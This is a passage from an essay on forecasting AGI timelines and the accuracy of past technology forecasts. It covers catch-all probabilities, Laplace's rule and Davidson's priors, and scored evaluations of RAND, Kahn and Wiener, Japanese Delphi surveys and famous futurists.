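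Rutherford may not have meant what he said, which would make the case weaker evidence that experts fail to see what is coming. *Advent calendar #23* summarises the historian John Jenkin's argument that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and dismissed the prospect in public to delay a terrible weapon. Jenkin is inferring a motive, and others who read the same record may take Rutherford at his word.

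The novelist H. G. Wells did better than the physicists did in their public statements. In *The World Set Free*, written in 1913, he imagined atomic power and atomic bombs, with the key discovery in 1933 and an atomic war in 1956. Szilard had read the book the year before his own idea. Wells knew nothing of neutrons or fission, so he was roughly right without being able to describe the steps involved. This is only one successful novel, though, and isn't evidence that novelists are well calibrated.

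### The arithmetic of the catch-all

In 1933, a physicist who listed every known route to atomic power and added up their chances would have got a total close to zero. Any sensible estimate had to come from the catch-all, the probability a forecaster reserves for everything not on the list.

Suppose a forecaster knows of four routes to AGI and gives each a 5% chance of succeeding by some date, independently of the others. The chance that all four fail is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18.5%. The forecaster then adds a catch-all, a 40% chance that some unlisted route succeeds by the same date, again independently. The chance that every route fails falls to 0.815 × 0.6, or about 49%, so the chance that at least one succeeds rises to about 51%.

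| Catch-all | Chance of AGI by the date |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 40% | 51% |
| 70% | 76% |

The forecaster cannot tell which row to use by studying the four known routes, and more research on them hardly helps either. With a catch-all of 40%, doubling the estimate for one known route to 10% raises the total only from 51% to 54%. Leaving out the catch-all does not avoid the problem, because that is the same as setting it to zero.

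Once someone has given a catch-all a starting probability, evidence can change it. Suppose astronomers give Vulcan a 90% chance of explaining Mercury's orbit and everything else 10%. They then run a search that would have an 80% chance of finding Vulcan if it existed, and they find nothing. The probability that Vulcan exists and they missed it is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, against 0.10 for everything else. Dividing each by their sum gives Vulcan 64% and the catch-all 36%. If they had started with a catch-all of 50%, the same failed search would have raised it to 83%.

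Mercury's orbit must have some explanation, so when astronomers lower the probability that the hypothetical planet Vulcan explains it, they must raise the probability of other explanations. Technology forecasters have a harder problem, because a technology such as AGI need not arrive by any particular date. When a promising route fails, they have to divide its probability between unknown routes and the possibility that nobody succeeds in time, and the failure gives them little evidence about how to divide it.

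A forecaster could instead estimate a starting value from history by collecting many old problems, finding out which solutions experts considered at the time, and counting how often the solution that eventually worked was not among them. To avoid the bias that Ruhmkorff found in Stanford's cases, the collection would have to include problems that people solved in the expected way and problems that nobody has solved. The result would be rough and would depend on which old problems the forecaster considered similar to AGI, but it would be better than a number with no evidence behind it.

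### Landau-Taylor's case against AGI timelines

In his essay *Against AGI Timelines*, Ben Landau-Taylor applied this kind of scepticism to predictions of when AGI will arrive. He wrote that the history of technology shows that "you can't time things like this". One of his examples is spaceflight, whose early theorists described some designs that engineers later built and many that nobody has built. He also criticised people who think AGI is near because they cannot think of any obstacles.

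That criticism is fair, and it follows from the same gap in imagination. Someone who cannot list every route to an invention has no reason to think they can list every obstacle. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen makes a similar point in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, where he observes that engineers have to know how to make a bridge hold weight, and that it won't hold merely because nothing is stopping it.

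The spaceflight example is less convincing. One critic replied that the unbuilt designs would have been ruinously expensive and earned nothing, and that people knew this at the time. If so, a forecaster who considered cost as well as physics could have predicted which designs would never be built. Companies expect AGI to make a lot of money, so they have a reason to keep trying that the designers of giant spacecraft never had.

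Another reader mostly agreed with the essay but objected that there is no default timeline to fall back on. By this reader's account, Landau-Taylor grants that arguments for a late AGI are as sketchy as those for an early one. His scepticism therefore cannot justify planning as though AGI were decades away. Someone who commits twenty years of savings to a plan that AGI would ruin is treating its early arrival as unlikely, whether or not they state a probability.

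This reply shows that people cannot avoid acting on some odds, but not that the odds they state are any good. A third reader thought the essay had the wrong title, because it argues well against certainty about dates but not against estimating them. On that reading, a forecaster should spread the probability over many decades. Landau-Taylor makes the stronger claim that nobody can time such things at all. That is a claim about how forecasts have performed, and a few examples from spaceflight cannot establish it.

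### An unknown number of missing ideas

In a 2023 interview, the chief executive of one of the leading AI companies described a catch-all. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company would have to expand on its existing approach in important ways, and *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* quotes him as saying, "I don't know what those ideas are. We're trying to find them."

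Benson-Tilsen bases his own forecast on such missing ideas. He expects the first AGI to combine a set of important ideas about intelligence. People already have some of them, such as probability, search and ways for a program to learn from its errors, but he thinks, without much confidence, that more are needed. Many of these ideas depend on earlier ones, so hiring more researchers does not speed up their discovery much. He gave AGI a 3–10% chance in the next 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in roughly the 45 years after that, with a median around 2075. He called these figures very rough because he had almost no idea how much more understanding was needed.

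He suggested modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long a fixed number of events take when they happen one after another at a steady average rate. Suppose each missing idea takes ten years on average. The chance of having all of them within twenty years is then 86% if one idea is missing, 32% if three are and 5% if five are. A forecaster who considers these three cases equally likely gets an overall chance of 41%. If the forecaster adds a fourth case, in which seven ideas are missing, and considers all four equally likely, the overall chance falls to 31%, even though nothing about AI has changed.

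How quickly ideas arrive matters as much as how many are needed. If each took five years on average instead of ten, the chance of finding five within twenty years would rise from 5% to 37%. Benson-Tilsen's estimate depends on a limited supply of people thinking deeply about intelligence, and that assumption becomes weaker as AI systems take over parts of the research.

Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Benson-Tilsen quotes, expects faster progress for a different reason. The computing power companies use for AI has been growing about four times as fast as it did for most of the field's history. If AGI requires some unknown amount of computing power, companies are now moving through the possible amounts very quickly, so their chance of reaching the required one in any given year is unusually high. Benson-Tilsen accepts the logic but replies that it holds only if everything AGI needs is growing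 that fast, and he thinks the supply of deep new ideas is not.

### When several people have the same idea

Many inventions have had several inventors, so assigning odds to future ones is less hopeless than it would be if each depended on a rare flash of individual genius. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that such cases are normal in science. He thought many discoveries have only one name attached because the other people working on them stopped when they heard that somebody had finished first.

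This suggests that an idea becomes likely once its ingredients exist and enough people are looking for it, whoever they are. For example, after news of fission spread in January 1939, a group in Paris and two in New York, one of which included Szilard, found within a few months that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons. If any one group had given up, the others would still have found it.

A discovery can be likely without being inevitable. Merton studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, pointed out in 1963 that chance alone produces nearly the same pattern. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, two people reach for the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, while nobody reaches for 368 of the apples. If discovery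 works like this, more than a third of the available discoveries could go unmade for the time being, even though many others are made more than once.

The reply also helps only after the ingredients exist. A forecaster in February 1939 could have given good odds on a chain reaction, but one in 1933 would have had to predict the discovery of fission, which nobody was looking for. Even Hahn and Strassmann had expected to find elements close to uranium. With AI, forecasters can measure some of the ingredients, such as computing power and the number of researchers, but they do not know whether the list is complete, which is the catch-all problem again.

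### A rate of success without a list of routes

Forecasters can avoid listing routes by looking only at how long people have tried and failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases around 1800. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. At the start, every value of that chance between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year works out at 1/(n + 2), so the chance of another failure is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To find the chance of k more failures in a row, multiply the yearly chances together:

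(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

Almost all the terms cancel, so the chance of at least one success in the next k years is 1 − (n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

The founders of AI research held their first workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If trials began then, researchers have failed for 70 years, and the chance of AGI in the next 20 years is 1 − 71/91, or 22%. But serious trials arguably began in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and researchers turned to the methods they use today. That leaves 14 failed years, and the chance rises to 1 − 15/35, or 57%. The two calculations differ only in whether they count the 56 years before 2012 as attempts.

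Both starting dates are defensible. Researchers in the 1960s were certainly trying to build thinking machines, but their computers were so weak that their failure may be poor evidence about anyone's chances now. The rule can't settle which date to use, because deciding which attempts count as similar requires a view about what building AGI requires.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found a more basic fault in Laplace's rule, which is that it gives the very first trial a 50% chance of success. Someone who used the rule at Dartmouth in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 95% chance (20/21) of arriving within twenty. That starting point may be harmless for the sun, about which Laplace's observer knows nothing else, but it is far too optimistic for one of the hardest problems engineers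 have ever attempted.

Davidson kept the idea of trials but let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1 in X, and n failures have occurred, the chance of success in the next k years under his preferred settings is k/(X + n + k − 1). Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule. The table applies this formula to the next 20 years for both starting dates.

| Chance of success in the first year | Trials began in 1956 | Trials began in 2012 |
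|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 22% | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 15% |
| 1 in 300 | 5% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% |

With a more believable first-year chance, the starting date matters much less, so most of the gap between 22% and 57% comes from Laplace's extreme optimism about the first trial, which takes many failures to offset. But the forecast then depends heavily on the first-year chance, and 70 years of failure do little to correct it. Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 has barely any reason to change their mind after 70 failures, because they expected those failures.

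Davidson tried to choose this number by looking at groups of similar projects, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science is explicitly trying to build. He favoured a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He also noted that the fact that AGI hasn't been built yet is not strong evidence that it won't arrive soon. In his framework, anyone who gave AGI much less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036 must have believed, before AI research began, that building it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

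The probability also depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson treated each calendar year as a trial, his central first-year chance gave a 4% probability of AGI by 2036. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. When he counted growth in the total work done by researchers instead, the probability rose to 8%. When he counted growth in the computing power behind the largest AI systems, it rose to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow so fast that many trials would fit into a few years. Shulman and Benson-Tilsen disagree about this choice. The 15% figure is more reasonable if computing power is the scarce input, and the lower figures are more reasonable if new ideas are scarce.

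Davidson combined these versions using weights he set by intuition, and reserved some probability for AGI being impossible. His central estimate of the chance of AGI was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% for 2036. He intended these figures as a starting point that leaves out any evidence about how close researchers are to AGI.

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model as a sequence of trials that each succeed or fail. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a "first trial" of AGI has no clear meaning and no sensible probability, and called the approach useless. Davidson's report answers the first part of this objection. The trials do not have to be real events, because a forecaster can get the same results by assigning probabilities directly to the total time, research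 or computing power that AGI will require. But someone still has to judge how much work it will take to build a machine that nobody yet knows how to build, and a forecaster who thinks it will probably take thirty years of effort will get very different odds from one who thinks it will take three hundred.

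## How accurate were the technology forecasts of the twentieth century?

Twentieth-century forecasters made thousands of predictions whose target dates have now passed. In 2019, Muehlhauser tried to use them to find out how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be, and concluded that we can learn little from them. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know how much to trust its own long-range forecasts.

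### Why the old record is hard to read

Vague wording was the most common problem. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000. They may have meant a single vaccine against all these diseases, which still does not exist, or a range of vaccines against common diseases, which doctors were already giving in 1964.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), a study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s, but could check only 435. Nobody knows whether the other 43% were more or less accurate than those. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000, but the researchers found two sources for the actual figure that disagreed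 substantially, one of which counted people from age 15. Other forecasts were about Yugoslavia and the Soviet Union in years when neither country existed.

Few of the old forecasters stated probabilities. Most wrote only "possibly" or "likely", or expressed no doubt at all. This makes their accuracy hard to judge, because if half of someone's predictions came true, that is a good result if they gave each a 50% chance and a terrible one if they gave each 90%. There is also usually no baseline for comparison, because nobody polled ordinary educated people in 1964 about the same list of inventions.

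The forecasters also had little reason to care about accuracy. Muehlhauser found that even the best-known long-range studies had apparently never been checked for accuracy by their own authors or funders. Forecasters rarely competed on the same questions either, so nobody can tell whether one method was more accurate than another.

These obstacles limit both the sceptics and their opponents, since each side needs the missing baseline to support its argument. The published scores are still informative, but only if the reader knows how the assessors counted a success.

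### What American experts missed in 1937

In 1937 the National Resources Committee, a planning body under President Franklin Roosevelt, published *Technological Trends and National Policy*. William Ogburn, the sociologist who had listed 148 inventions made independently by more than one person, directed the work. The committee hoped to identify inventions that would affect American life over the next 10 to 25 years, and specialists in farming, mining, transport, communications and other fields each forecast developments in their own field.

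Ogburn based this horizon on the sensible theory that about thirty years usually pass between an invention's origins and its social effects. If so, the inventions that would matter in 1960 already existed in 1937, and a forecaster only had to find them. The thirteen that the committee picked out for special attention included television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning and the mechanical cotton picker, all of which became important. They also included petrol made from coal and "tray agriculture" (growing crops in trays of liquid), which remained marginal in the United States.

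Critics usually remember the report for omissions such as nuclear energy, antibiotics, jet aircraft and electronic computers. Only nuclear energy depended on a discovery that nobody had yet made, since Hahn and Strassmann found the evidence for fission a year and a half later. Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929. Frank Whittle had patented a jet engine in 1930 and ran one on a test bench a few months before the report appeared. Alan Turing had just published the theory of a general-purpose computer.

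So Ogburn's theory was mostly right, but the forecast still failed. In 1937 penicillin was one of thousands of laboratory curiosities, and specialists had no way to tell that it would matter. Unconceived alternatives are therefore only part of a forecaster's difficulty, because the decisive idea may already exist and experts may have no good reason to pick it out.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by other Americans with what had happened since, and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Specialists in a technology predicted it no better than other people did. People who predicted that things would stay the same were about as accurate as people who predicted change, which counts against the idea that forecasters of the time failed mainly because they were too excited.

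### RAND asks its panels for dates

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran the first well-known Delphi survey on long-range technology at RAND in 1964. In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions in several rounds, see a summary of the group's answers after each round and may revise their own. Gordon and Helmer sent four rounds of questionnaires, covering up to fifty years ahead, to panels on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. For many events, they reported the year by which the typical panellist gave the event an even chance of having happened.

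Mullins checked 61 of their forecasts and reported a success rate of 16.4%, the lowest of any document with more than 15 checked forecasts, although the printed count of 11 successes would make it 18%. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1964 for 1984 had to happen between 1978 and 1990.

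That rule is strict for a forecast meant as an even chance. If the panels had been well calibrated, about half of the events should have happened by the stated year, including any that happened much earlier. The panels fail this more lenient test too, since only about a third of the events had happened at all by 2018.

On average, the events that did happen arrived about six years earlier than expected. The experts apparently predicted too many inventions but allowed too much time for the ones that arrived. Some of this gap may come from badly worded forecasts, though. One panel expected the military to have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984, but Mullins's researchers noted that American soldiers had carried the bazooka since 1942. They suspected they had misunderstood the forecast.

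### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had left RAND to co-found the Hudson Institute, became the most famous futurist of his time with *The Year 2000* (1967), written with Anthony Wiener. The book lists one hundred technical innovations as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with backgrounds in science and industry to grade the whole list.

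The panellists marked each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or better, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard. The best-rated were cheap worldwide communication, "pervasive business use of computers", satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses for lasers. The worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, cheap defence against ballistic missiles, and human hibernation for a few hours or days.

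Other graders got similar totals, so the overall result doesn't depend much on who does the grading. The futurist Andy Hines thought Albright's result seemed low, so he went through the list himself and found that 49 forecasts had clearly come true by 2000 and about another 25 had come close. Mullins checked 32 forecasts from the book under the 30% rule and counted 12 successes, or 37.5%. Albright's panellists did disagree about many of the vaguer items, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

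Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They said they would probably endorse 90–95% of the forecasts on the list. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) worked out what this probably meant from the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, each item on the first list had a probability above 83%.

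Suppose they had given each of the hundred a 92% chance. With 45 successes, their Brier score would be 0.45 × (0.92 − 1)² + 0.55 × 0.92², or about 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each a 50% chance.

Kahn and Wiener said that their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. They also warned that studies looking more than five or ten years ahead are usually too uncertain to guide policy directly, and that the most surprising outcome over several decades would be no surprises at all. These warnings were sound, but Kahn and Wiener did not apply them to their own list, which they called "very likely".

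### Japan keeps asking

The Japanese government has run Delphi surveys of experts on future technology about every five years since 1971, and it has later checked the forecasts, which almost nobody else has done. Each survey looks about thirty years ahead. The first covered 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, covered 1,149. Each of the two received around 2,400 responses.

Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reported that about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys had come true, a far higher share than the RAND panels achieved with the same method. But the Japanese assessors counted partial successes, and they did not compare predicted dates with actual ones because the actual dates were often hard to determine. In *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), Tokyo's Institute for Future Engineering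 (未来工学研究所) separated full from partial successes about twenty years after each survey.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Japan's experts were mostly right if partial successes count, and slightly better in 1992 (68%) than in 1971 (64%), but on full successes alone they were mostly wrong and became steadily worse. Some topics also had years left to run when the assessors checked them. Yokoo found that the share of full successes grows with time, though roughly 30% of topics seem never to come true.

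The individual failures are more informative than the totals. Experts in 1992 expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 and wide industrial use of room-temperature superconductors by 2008, and neither exists. In each survey, experts expected that within 15 to 20 years there would be a way to prevent cancer from spreading, and the expected date moved later each time. But experts surveyed just before February 1997 expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells around 2015. That February, a Scottish team announced that it had already cloned Dolly the sheep this way, and that she had been born seven months earlier.

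Yokoo blames the Delphi method for misses like this one. The organisers report the median answer and encourage outliers to reconsider, so a few people who know that a breakthrough is close have little effect on the result. That may be true, but an ordinary single-round survey would also have reported a median far from 1996, and the people who knew about Dolly were keeping her existence secret.

Sometimes the experts foresaw a function but not the technology that would provide it. In 1992 they expected ISDN, a digital telephone network, to connect almost every country by 2004, but the internet did so instead. In the fourth and fifth surveys, the assessors cited the emergence of a competing technology as a reason for about 30% of the failures. The ISDN forecast would still have been useful to a business planning to send data abroad cheaply, but an investor who bought into ISDN equipment because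 of it would have lost money.

### Two ways to count a hit

Two studies that pooled forecasts from many authors reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked 310 forecasts. Those with horizons of up to ten years succeeded about 38% of the time, and those with longer horizons only 14% of the time. They concluded that long-term forecasts "have a worse success rate than a random guess". *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, a philosophy paper, quotes this conclusion as evidence that the distant future is hard to predict.

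Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, were much more favourable, concluding that long-range technology forecasts can be "quite accurate". They took 81 statements about land warfare in or around 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 to 1, and the average grade was 0.76.

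Much of the gap comes from different scoring rules. Fye and colleagues used the 30% window that Mullins, a co-author, later applied to the RAND survey. If a forecast made in 1996 said a weapon would be available in 2020, the horizon would be 24 years and the window would run from about 2013 to 2027. Kott and Perconti required only that by 2020 someone in any technologically advanced country had tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into experimental use.

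| First available | Within 30% of the horizon | Available by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Miss | Hit |
| 2018 | Hit | Hit |
| 2025 | Hit | Miss |
| 2035 | Miss | Miss |

A planner deciding when to buy the weapon needs the stricter test of timing. The second rule is reasonable for a planner who only wants to know which research to fund, because it may matter little to them whether the weapon arrives in 2005 or 2018.

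Forecasts of things that already exist also get credit under the second rule. One of the 81 statements is that "a tank munition will be laser-guided", but Soviet tanks had been firing laser-guided missiles from their guns since the 1980s. The forecaster may have had something more advanced in mind, but the wording doesn't require it. The assessors could also give partial credit, but 71 of the 81 statements scored exactly 0 or 1.

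Kott and Perconti were strict in one respect. When a forecaster had written that a technology was possible if research went well, they changed this to a flat statement that it would be available.

They also offered a more generous measure, which counted a statement as correct if it pointed to an area where researchers had made significant progress and were still working. 89% of the statements passed, but this test is hard to fail. A 1964 forecast that fusion power stations would be running by 2000 would pass, because physicists have made significant progress on fusion and are still working on it.

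Neither verdict counts technologies the forecasters failed to mention. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation and add that failing to foresee a weapon is as serious as wrongly expecting one. Their method would not have lowered the 1937 report's score for omitting penicillin and the jet engine.

The finding that forecasters did worse than a random guess is also weaker than it sounds. It covers forecasts made 11 to 20 years ahead, because Fye and colleagues removed longer ones as outliers. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), their team then repeated the work with 1,055 forecasts and found them generally more accurate than uninformed guesses, though still less accurate at longer horizons. In Mullins's 2018 study, which covered population, energy and economics as well as technology, accuracy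 did not fall with the horizon. About a third of the forecasts succeeded, whether the horizon was ten years, 11 to 20 years or more than 20.

The 30% rule may partly explain that flat result, because it allows larger errors at longer horizons. A ten-year forecast has to be right to within three years, and a thirty-year forecast to within nine. Forecasters' errors could therefore triple over that range without lowering their scores.

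The imaginary guesser is also an odd baseline. Mullins assumed that the guesser picks a horizon at random between 1 and 36 years and that the event happens at random within a period of 59 years. The window then averages about 12 years, or about a fifth of the period, and her exact figure for the guesser's chance of success was 21%. The calculation assumes that every event will happen, so even a guesser who predicts human hibernation gets a one in five chance of success. Muehlhauser did not find this baseline convincing in either study, and a poll of well-read people from the 1960s would have been a much better one.

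Mullins also overstated her result. She reported that every forecasting method beat random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time, although forecasts from expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time in her final sample. She tested statistically for evidence that a method was worse than guessing, and treated the lack of such evidence as proof that it was better. The sample as a whole did beat guessing, with a success rate of about 35%. Among the methods with a reasonable number of cases, forecasts based on numerical trends did best, at 49%.

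Fye and colleagues had also found numerical methods the most accurate, but only for predicting when something would happen. Experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. This helps explain the disagreement with Kott and Perconti, since experts will look more accurate in a study that ignores dates than in one that requires forecasts to get them right.

### Are famous futurists any better?

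Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, tried to settle the question by hiring the consultancy Arb Research to collect and score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb counted only predictions about the real world, not the plots of their stories. Karnofsky chose the three because they were long known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because their predictions had come true. He published his conclusion in June 2022 as *The track record of futurists seems … fine*.

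Heinlein's forecasts were the least accurate. In a 1950 article, he predicted that by 2000 people would have conquered cancer and tooth decay and would be building a ship to travel to the nearest star. He also expected telephones small enough to carry in a handbag. Asimov did better, and in 2014 newspapers praised his 1964 article describing that year. He had foreseen video calls and estimated the world's population at 6.5 billion, when it was about 7.3 billion. But he had also expected underground suburban houses to be fairly common. As Kott and Perconti point out, the newspapers offered anecdotes but didn't count hits and misses, which is why a systematic collection like Arb's was worth making.

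Karnofsky was answering people who call long-range prediction hopeless. He thought enough of the three writers' predictions had come true to refute that view, though he did not claim that the writers were reliable. He added that they had made their predictions fairly casually, so people who work harder and state probabilities might do better.

The programmer Dan Luu was far harsher. In *Futurist predictions*, he started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that those whose predictions he could grade had poor records. He put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. Luu blamed the futurists' methods. He said Kurzweil assumed that exponential progress had to continue, interpreted data optimistically and wrote about many subjects he knew only superficially.

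Kurzweil assessed his own predictions very differently, claiming, according to Hines, that 78% were exactly right and only 3% were wrong. The two men probably graded different sets of predictions, but that can hardly explain the whole gap. A friendly grader and a hostile one could easily disagree about whether a prediction that people will "routinely" use some device came true. Hines also reports that he and his colleagues found about 67% of their own forecasts accurate.

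Luu's evidence is more useful than Karnofsky's for deciding whether to believe a particular futurist, because Luu looked at how each one reached a prediction. It does not show that long-range forecasting is hopeless, since most of these futurists made little effort to be calibrated. Karnofsky's evidence does not show much skill. To judge whether Asimov's successes were impressive, we would need to know how many of them an ordinary engineer in 1964 would also have predicted.

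### Why computing was easier

Albright judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication to be right, but half or fewer in each of his other eight fields, which included health, materials, transport and defence. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because other collections of forecasts show the same pattern. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for forecasts of technologies that gather or process information, such as sensors, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why. Among Japanese forecasts, a high share of those about information technology fully succeeded, while those about transport and energy did poorly.

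Albright's explanation is that computers had been getting steadily cheaper and more capable, that anyone could see this in 1967, and that the trend continued. Moore's law is the best-known version of this trend. Kahn and Wiener only had to ask what people would do with computing if it cost far less, without knowing how engineers would make better chips.

A weakness of Albright's explanation is that other trends looked equally strong in 1967. In the previous forty years, airliners had gone from propellers to jets, and chemists had produced nylon, polythene and many new drugs. The economist John Kay observes that someone who projected the pace of change in materials, transport and medicines forward from 1966 would have expected far more progress than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. So Albright can explain why the computing forecasts succeeded, but a forecaster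 in 1967 who trusted every strong trend would have been wrong about most of them.

Most of the computing forecasts also depended on chips getting cheaper. If that had stopped in 1975, they would have failed together, so an 80% score on that part of the list is closer to evidence of one correct forecast than of a dozen independent ones.

Some of the forecasts were also safe. American organisations already had tens of thousands of computers in 1967, so "pervasive business use of computers" mainly required existing customers to buy more and others to copy them. Human hibernation was a riskier forecast because nobody had ever achieved it.

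Computing also met fewer obstacles outside the laboratory. A company that wanted a computer could buy one, and each purchase helped to pay for the next generation. The Japanese assessors found that cost was one of the main reasons for failure in energy, transport and construction, where somebody has to pay for power stations and railways before anyone benefits. Other technologies met public opposition as well. The US government tested nuclear excavation in 1962 by blasting a crater nearly 400 metres wide in Nevada. The technique worked, but the government later gave it up because of fallout, cost and public opposition.

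### The effects that forecasters missed

Forecasters who were right about computers were often wrong about what computers would do to society. Wise found a similar pattern in older forecasts, in which predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

Kahn and Wiener described a leisure society in which people would work 7.5 hours a day, four days a week, for 39 weeks a year, or about 1,100 hours a year after holidays. Americans in 2000 worked roughly 1,800 hours. The expected machines had arrived and the country had become much richer, but people mostly used the gains to consume more instead of working less, a choice that no forecast about hardware could have predicted.

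The Japanese surveys show the same gap on a smaller scale. In 1971 experts described worldwide reservation systems, in 1987 online exchanges for second-hand goods, and in 1992 a searchable electronic library of books and films. These forecasts describe well services that people now use every day. But none of the topics that Yokoo picks out as successes mentions that online advertising would ruin many newspapers, or that strangers would spend hours a day arguing with one another. Those effects depended on later business models and on what people turned out to enjoy.

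Businesses with money at stake made similar mistakes. The economist Nathan Rosenberg, whose examples appear in *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, points out that the telegraph company Western Union turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. Bell had already invented the telephone, but Western Union's managers misjudged what people would want it for.

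Forecasters did foresee some effects. The 1937 report asked whether the mechanical cotton picker would drive surplus farm workers out of the South and into northern cities. Several million people made that move over the next three decades, although wartime jobs and racial oppression also drove them. This effect was easier to foresee because a machine that does the work of dozens of pickers, whatever its design, leaves them needing another way to make a living.

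## Why did early AI researchers expect thinking machines so soon?

Forecasters in the 1960s were mostly right that computers would become cheap and common, but the founders of AI research were much too optimistic about how soon computers would think. Between 1955 and 1970, several of them expected machines to match human intelligence within a generation or less. People still quote these predictions as proof that AI researchers always promise too much, though some of the quotations are doubtful or leave out important context.

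### What the founders predicted

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) introduced the term "artificial intelligence". In it, four researchers asked for money to bring ten people to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. They conjectured that people could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems that summer.

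Fifty years later John McCarthy, one of the four, said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was harder than they had thought. But the application gave no date for a thinking machine, and "a significant advance" is too vague to judge as met or missed.

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were much bolder. On 14 November 1957, Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that the two had written together, making four predictions for the next ten years. The speech was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

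| Prediction for 1967 | Closest match |
|---|---|
| "A digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A program proved a 60-year-old conjecture in algebra in 1996 |
| A computer will write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | No agreed date |
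| "Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of general statements about such programs | Has not happened |

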